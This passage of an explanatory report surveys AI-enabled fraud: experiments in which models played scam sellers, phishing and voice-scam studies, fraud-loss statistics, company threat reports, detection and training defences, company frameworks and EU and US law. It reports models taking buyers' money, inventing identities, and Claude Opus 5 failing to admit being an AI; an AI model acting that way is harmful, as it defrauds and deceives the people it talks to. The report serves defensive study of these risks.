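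Mai and colleagues did not test a group of people looking for the same information with a search engine, so the comparison with the web relies on expert judgement. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least helpful of them, whereas its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took money from 78 of Squire's buyers. The two studies gave the models different tasks, so these results don't show that Anthropic's safeguards got worse. A scammer who already knows how to run a delivery-fee scam doesn't need advice and only needs someone to answer the messages.

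### Phishing emails and telephone calls

Mai and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate phishing messages aimed at more than 600 British members of parliament. The study showed that personalised messages had become easy to mass-produce, but it did not show that they would fool anyone. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested automated phishing on human volunteers. Mai and colleagues also summarise a later study by Heiding and Lermen, in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers.

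The 11% shows that a phishing email can work often enough to be worth sending. An email costs almost nothing, so even a far lower rate would be profitable if the stolen password were worth something. The figure can't be compared with the share of people who would pay a stranger after a conversation, because a phishing email can succeed with one careless click.

Telephone fraud used to be harder to automate because the caller has to listen and reply in real time. According to Squire, by 2024 Fang and colleagues had built voice agents that could carry out common telephone scams from start to finish. The hacking conference DEF CON now regularly holds an AI version of its telephone deception contest.

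Badhe's *ScamAgents* (2025) compared transcripts of 50 simulated scam calls with transcripts of 50 real ones. Five people rated them from 1 to 5. The simulated calls scored nearly as high as the real ones, with 3.4 against 3.6 for plausibility and 3.6 against 3.9 for persuasiveness. But the raters read at their own pace, without a caller telling them that their bank account was under attack. The ratings don't show whether people would stay on the line, or whether an awkward pause or an odd voice would make them suspicious.

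### Losses from fraud and losses traced to AI

If models could run all these scams cheaply, one might expect to find the effects in crime statistics. Total reported losses are certainly large. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, including $17.7 billion to fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), which draws on FBI figures. The losses in complaints that mention AI are much smaller:

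| Type of crime, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
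| Non-payment or non-delivery | $503 million | $4 million | 0.7% |
| Advance-fee fraud | $156 million | $2 million | 1.1% |
| All internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise includes CEO fraud. The FBI classes support scams and government impersonation as call-centre fraud, which cost people $2.9 billion. Less than 1% of those losses were reported in complaints that mention AI, so as far as victims can tell, people still make most of the calls.

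Victims often can't tell whether software wrote the messages, though. In 2025, an FBI operation contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them had not realised they were being scammed, so they could hardly report the use of such software. The FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

The count may also include losses that AI did not cause. It covers complaints with AI-related information, and a victim of a fake trading program advertised as "AI-powered" could well mention AI. The $893 million is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the losses AI has caused.

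Small frauds, the kind that cheap automated conversation helps most, barely appear in these statistics. The average loss was about $20,000 in advance-fee complaints and about $8,900 in non-delivery complaints, so people who lose $35 on a patio set evidently seldom report it to the FBI. If an automated scam took $35 from 100,000 people and all of them complained, the total of $3.5 million would still be less than 0.02% of reported losses.

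The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a larger collection of complaints that includes the FBI's, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), people reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, about $3.5 billion of it to impostors. Reported losses have risen by nearly 430% since 2020, which makes the 2020 total about $3 billion.

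Nearly half of that rise came before most scammers could have used a capable chatbot. Losses had already reached nearly $9 billion in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. Models may have contributed to the later growth, but losses were already rising steeply without them.

Most victims of fraud never report it. The FTC estimates that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, about 16 times the reported amount. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated 2025 losses at $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The AI estimate therefore seems to be the FBI's $893 million multiplied by a general allowance for unreported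 crime, so it has all the problems of the original count.

Figures from elsewhere don't fill the gap. Mai and colleagues cite a City of London Police total of £106 million a year for romance fraud in Britain, but that includes fraud committed without AI. The United Nations estimates of people trapped in scam compounds don't measure losses.

### What AI companies have seen

Companies that run chatbots can see some things that victims can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam networks that used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. The cases included romance scams and fake legal services, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that the scammers typically combined AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.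 These reports mostly show models writing material for human scammers, with little evidence of models running whole conversations by themselves.

Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters in October 2025 that the cases showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to Scripps News. He meant this as reassurance, and it would be reassuring for crimes that require rare expertise. But small scams require very little expertise and were limited by the cost of labour, so an efficiency gain may be all a scammer needs.

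OpenAI can report only on accounts it has caught misusing its models. A scammer who runs an open-weight model on a private computer won't appear in any company's threat report. The three sellers that most often invented an identity for Squire's guarded buyer were all open-weight models. The reports from 2025 and early 2026 also predate the models that Squire tested. The reports are good evidence of how some criminals worked at that time, but they can't show how common fully automated scams are now.

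Language models also help potential victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI scam operations* estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. The report doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated this ratio, which leaves out people who never ask ChatGPT whether something is a scam. If these figures are right, scammers use ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month.

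## Safeguards, company policies and law

A scam conversation involves the company that runs the model, the platform that carries the messages, the victim and usually a bank. Any of them can stop the scam before the scammer gets any money, but each sees only part of it. The model's developer sees only the text, for example, and the bank sees only the payment.

### In the model

The earliest chance to stop a scam is in the model's own reply. In Squire's marketplace experiment, some models protected the buyer by refusing to play the seller, giving a warning or agreeing to payment on delivery. A refusal prevents the fraud but also turns away an honest person giving away a patio set. Payment on delivery protects the buyer and barely inconveniences an honest seller, so the model doesn't have to judge who is honest. Few frauds have such a safe alternative. When a model befriends someone on a scammer's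 behalf, for example, there are no payment terms to change.

Developers are still improving how models respond to criminal requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra handles requests to help commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it works as an agent, and it turns down fewer harmless requests. OpenAI can also make the model more cautious with users the company considers high-risk. The overview gives no figures for fraud, and Squire's experiment didn't include Astra.

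OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safety training could become less reliable after many messages. The company now reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards, including in longer exchanges. That should help against users who try to get around the safeguards gradually, but less against a romance scam, in which no single request is one the model would refuse. A scammer can also avoid long sessions by giving the model a daily summary, as the researchers did in the week-long trust experiment.

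Training models never to persuade anyone would rule out the conversations that weakened belief in conspiracy theories, and would stop health chatbots from encouraging people to take their medicine. A narrower rule can work better. For example, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly worse at debunking them. Such a rule does little against scams built on affection, because they can use messages like "I thought of you at lunch", which give a fact-checker little to check.

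### In the conversation

A rule that chatbots must identify themselves should hinder romance scams far more than honest campaigns, because a romance scam relies on the victim believing that the chatbot is a person. By contrast, telling participants the model's aim made no detectable difference in the conspiracy experiments. The rule would be hard to enforce, since a scammer who copies a model's messages into WhatsApp can delete the disclosure.

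Labels that do reach the user may not help much either. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Adding "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the effect. In another experiment it cites, people often chose the promoted product even after working out what the assistant was doing.

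Limits on message length and speed would remove the advantage in speed and volume of text that put models ahead of champion debaters. The limits might suit a chatbot that campaigns in an election, but programmers would not want to wait a minute and a half for fifty words of code. Such limits would also not hinder scammers who already slow their models down to pass as human. A limit on how many strangers one account can contact would hurt small frauds more, because they need thousands of conversations to make much money.

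The moderation filters that failed on romance-baiting checked one turn at a time, and researchers are now trying to detect scams from the whole conversation. *Making Sense of Scams* (2026) similarly criticizes existing phishing warnings for relying on signals from isolated moments and doing little to help people see how a risk develops. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) treats detection as an estimate that changes with each new message. It focuses on customer service, where staff may learn only after several turns who contacted the customer and what payment they wanted.

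About three-quarters of the scam incidents in that study combined at least two of the tactics the researchers looked for. A detector that checks only one message will miss the combination. Each additional tactic was associated with a 26% higher expected loss, though the tactics may not have caused the extra loss, since a scammer who keeps someone talking for longer has time to use more tactics and collect more payments.

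Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when scams are rare. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is a scam, and that the detector catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations. These are the results for a million conversations:

| | Scams | Other conversations | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
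| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are right, or about 1 in 106. Catching every scam would raise this only to about 1 in 101. For half of the alerts to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 innocent conversations.

Whether such a detector is useful depends on what the company does after an alert. Closing 10,000 accounts to stop 95 scams would be indefensible, but showing 10,000 people a one-line reminder might be fine. A company can also use the detector where scams are more common. If 1 in 100 conversations about paying a new acquaintance is a scam, the detector would produce 95 correct alerts and 99 false ones in 10,000 of these conversations, so about half of its alerts would be correct.

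*SCRIPTMIND* (2026), which tests live scam detection during a simulated phone call from a fake prosecutor, notes that the detector has only the spoken words to go on. This makes it hard to tell genuine calls from fraudulent ones and raises the risk of false alarms.

Monitoring everything also takes computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its strongest models adds roughly 20% to the computation they need. That system watches for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of detecting fraud. But one of Squire's conversations cost 1.5 cents, and a 20% increase would add only 0.3 cents, which suggests that money isn't the main obstacle. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because recognising a six-week romance scam might require keeping and reading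 six weeks of users' private messages, nearly all of them from people who aren't involved in any scam.

### Around the victim

An identity check works only if the proof comes from a source the stranger doesn't control. A model can invent a name or phone number, as some did in Squire's experiment. Calling a bank on the number printed on one's own card is a better check. If the offer is a free patio set, seeing the furniture before paying anything is better still.

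A payment delay gives people time to make such checks. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have good reason to suspect fraud. They must usually refund customers tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, so they have a reason to use that power. A three-day hold should work well against a fake official who demands money within the hour. It is probably weaker against romance-baiting, because someone who has trusted a person for two months is likely to still trust them three days later. Victims of investment scams may also move money into their own cryptocurrency account before sending it to the scammer, and the refund rules don't cover transfers to an account the customer controls.

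#### Warnings during a chat

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether software could warn people at the right moment. Their program, AI Watchdog, adds an animated dog to the browser. The dog follows the chat and alerts the user when a separate model detects one of five tactics, such as flattery, favouring a brand or implying that the chatbot has human feelings.

In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used these tactics at set points. Two groups learned about the tactics beforehand, two received warnings when the tactics appeared, and a control group received neither. In each pair, one group also had to respond, which the researchers hoped would make people think harder.

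The control group followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. Simple warnings during the chat lowered this to 53.7%, and none of the other versions had a statistically significant effect. The rate was 63.0% among people who received the same warnings but also had to write a response. With about 30 people per group, the study was too small to show whether the extra effort made the warnings less effective or the difference was due to chance.

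The warnings apparently worked without making people better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery least often (4% of cases) but followed the advice that came with it most often (77%). Testing whether people can recognise tactics may therefore be a poor way to find out whether they can resist them.

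The decisions in this experiment involved holidays and slides, not savings, and more than half of the manipulative recommendations still succeeded. Manipulation would also be much rarer in ordinary use than in conversations designed to contain it, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly, and that a faulty monitor can steer people away from accurate information. A warning system that is usually wrong could have both effects.

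More evidence supports teaching people about manipulative tactics in advance. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that such training improved people's judgement of what to believe without making them distrust everything. But most of this evidence comes from static media such as social media posts, where nobody answers the reader's doubts.

#### Practice with simulated scams

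Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, tested four kinds of anti-scam training on 144 older adults in China. All four groups received written material about fraud, and the control group received only that. The second group also chatted with GPT-4o playing a scammer, the third tried to talk a victim played by GPT-4o out of a scam, and the fourth read a conversation between a scammer and a victim. Participants then read new scam conversations and chose the warning signs they saw from a list of six.

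The researchers calculated each score as

score = 2 × correct choices / (all choices + signs actually present)

If a conversation contains three signs and a person chooses four, two of them correctly, the score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57. A perfect score is 1.

People who had faced the scammer or advised the victim scored significantly higher than the control group, but people who had only read a conversation did not. Those who advised the victim had the highest average, possibly because they saw more of the scam. All three warning signs came up in 90% of their practice conversations, but in only 35% of those with the scammer, where participants often lost interest or left early, which is the right response to a scammer.

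The test contained no honest conversations, so it doesn't show whether training also made people suspicious of their own bank. It also didn't penalise blanket suspicion very heavily, since someone who chose all six signs when only three were present would score 0.67.

About a month later, Deng and colleagues retested 84 of the participants and found no significant differences between the groups. The trained groups' scores had stayed much the same, but the control group's had risen slightly, and three of the four groups had fewer than 20 people left. The study offers good evidence of an immediate benefit but very little evidence either way about whether it lasts.

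People who recognise warning signs in a test may still lose money to a scam. An earlier field experiment by AARP, an American organisation for older people, came closer to measuring whether people keep their money. According to Deng and colleagues, participants became less susceptible to scams after advising others not to fall for fraudulent telemarketing. Practising against a chatbot may not prepare people for a romance scam. One participant in the Chinese study said the simulation lacked the warmth of real scammers' language.

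### Company policies

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, treated persuasion as a major risk. Its highest danger level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, according to the blogger thezvi, who quotes it in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the revised version (2025), the company tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm would have to kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness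 Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Fraud comes close to meeting most of the criteria in OpenAI's framework. Researchers can measure at least some of the relevant abilities, and stolen savings are often gone for good. Automated conversation may also count as new, because the test is whether someone could already have caused the harm at the same cost without advanced AI. But fraud falls short on severity. All the internet crime that Americans reported in 2025 cost them about $20 billion, and even double that would be far below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars.

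Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions to the change. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research organisations, said the change ignored context because persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies downgrading risks just as models came close to posing them.

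One safety researcher, speaking anonymously, thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is harder to define than a chemical attack and difficult to test for before release. Such testing is difficult, but Google DeepMind's experiments have since shown that a company can do it if it is willing to pay.

thezvi objects to the requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. People can reverse the effects of persuasion only if they want to, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them not to. No experiment has shown persuasion that strong. Most effects on political opinions fade, and a single conversation was enough to correct the false conspiracy claims. But the policy is meant to prepare for abilities that models don't have yet. OpenAI even has a separate list of research topics for risks that don't meet the criteria, and it left persuasion off that list too.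 That is harder to justify than removing it from the main one.

OpenAI now covers the subject again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document written to satisfy regulators. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over AI. OpenAI has defined levels of dangerous ability for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

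Monitoring is a sensible way to find propaganda networks, because their many linked accounts may expose them. It works less well against manipulation in private conversations, because some users will already have been harmed before the company notices. The examples in OpenAI's definition are about influence operations and elections, not fraud against individuals. According to Constantin, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but the events behind that decision concerned hacking.

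Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, adding a threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviours in high-stakes contexts, causing harm on a severe scale (Google DeepMind, 2025). The definition refers to change over the course of interactions with the model, so it suits long conversations better than a test of single messages would. The threshold is still exploratory, and a small fraud would be unlikely to reach its "severe scale" either.

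In explaining the policy, King distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits their weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. Each definition combines a method with an outcome, so a chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting doesn't clearly fit either.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but made no commitments about them because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood. Its usage policy does forbid fraud, and the constitution it uses to train Claude tells the model not to manipulate people or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. These rules don't guarantee how a model will behave. Claude Opus 5, for example, failed to admit to being an AI when simply asked.

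### European and American law

The European Union's AI Act contains an explicit ban on some manipulation by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited companies and others from selling or using an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
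3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a deceptive technique. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

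Regulators don't have to prove that a company wanted to distort anyone's decision, because a distorting effect is enough. This avoids part of the dispute about whether software can intend anything, although people could still argue about whether the word "purposefully" excludes techniques that nobody planned.

The Act's requirement of significant harm rules out many cases. A fake investment that takes someone's pension clearly meets it, but a fake $35 delivery fee probably doesn't, at least for a single victim. A companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving is harder to judge. Ten extra minutes of chat are trivial, but months of lost sleep might count, because the Act's introduction mentions harm that accumulates over time when a system exploits vulnerable people. A political chatbot that openly presents facts for one side would almost certainly be legal.

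From August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation from their most capable models. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, and it mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

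The code therefore does more than Article 5 to address mass influence, because a company has to assess the risk before anyone proves harm to a particular person, but it does less about scams that target one ordinary person at a time.

The United States has no national ban like Article 5. It relies on fraud law and on narrower rules about bots:

| Rule | In force since | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
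| Federal wire fraud law | 1952 | Makes fraud by electronic communication a crime, usually with up to 20 years in prison |
| California bot law | July 2019 | Bans deceptively passing off a bot as a person online to sell something or influence a vote |
| Federal impersonation rule | April 2024 | Bans posing as a business or government body |
| New York companion law | November 2025 | Requires companion apps to remind users that they are not talking to a person, including every three hours in long sessions |
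| California companion law | January 2026 | Requires companion apps to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might be misled |

The federal impersonation rule, as adopted in 2024, doesn't cover someone who pretends to be an ordinary private person, as romance-baiting scammers usually do at first. Wire fraud law covers the theft itself, whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

California's newer law on the most advanced models covers much larger disasters. OpenAI, which designed its framework partly to comply with the law, describes the threshold as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Thousands of separate $35 thefts would probably not count as a single incident.

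Disclosure laws mainly change what legitimate businesses do, including those that would prefer their customers not to know they are talking to a chatbot. Showing that a company concealed a chatbot is easier than proving that the chatbot's conversations manipulated anyone. But a fine for hiding a bot is unlikely to deter a scammer who already risks 20 years in prison, especially one in a compound in Myanmar that American police can't reach.

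### When scammers run their own models

A scammer who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can escape most of the defences that depend on the model's developer. The developer can't read the conversations, close the account, slow down the replies or add a disclosure. The model's safety training remains at first, but people can remove it, and several open-weight models in Squire's experiment took the buyer's money even with that training intact. Release policies don't help once people have downloaded the model, because the developer can't take those copies back.

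A scammer who uses a language model still has to reach victims and collect their money. A marketplace can limit how many people a new account contacts, a messaging app can warn users about strangers, and a bank can delay a suspicious transfer. None of these measures depends on which model wrote the messages, or on whether a model wrote them.

Potential victims can also run their own software to detect manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an open-weight model as AI Watchdog's detector partly so that it could eventually run on the user's computer, where it could check private conversations without sending them to another company.
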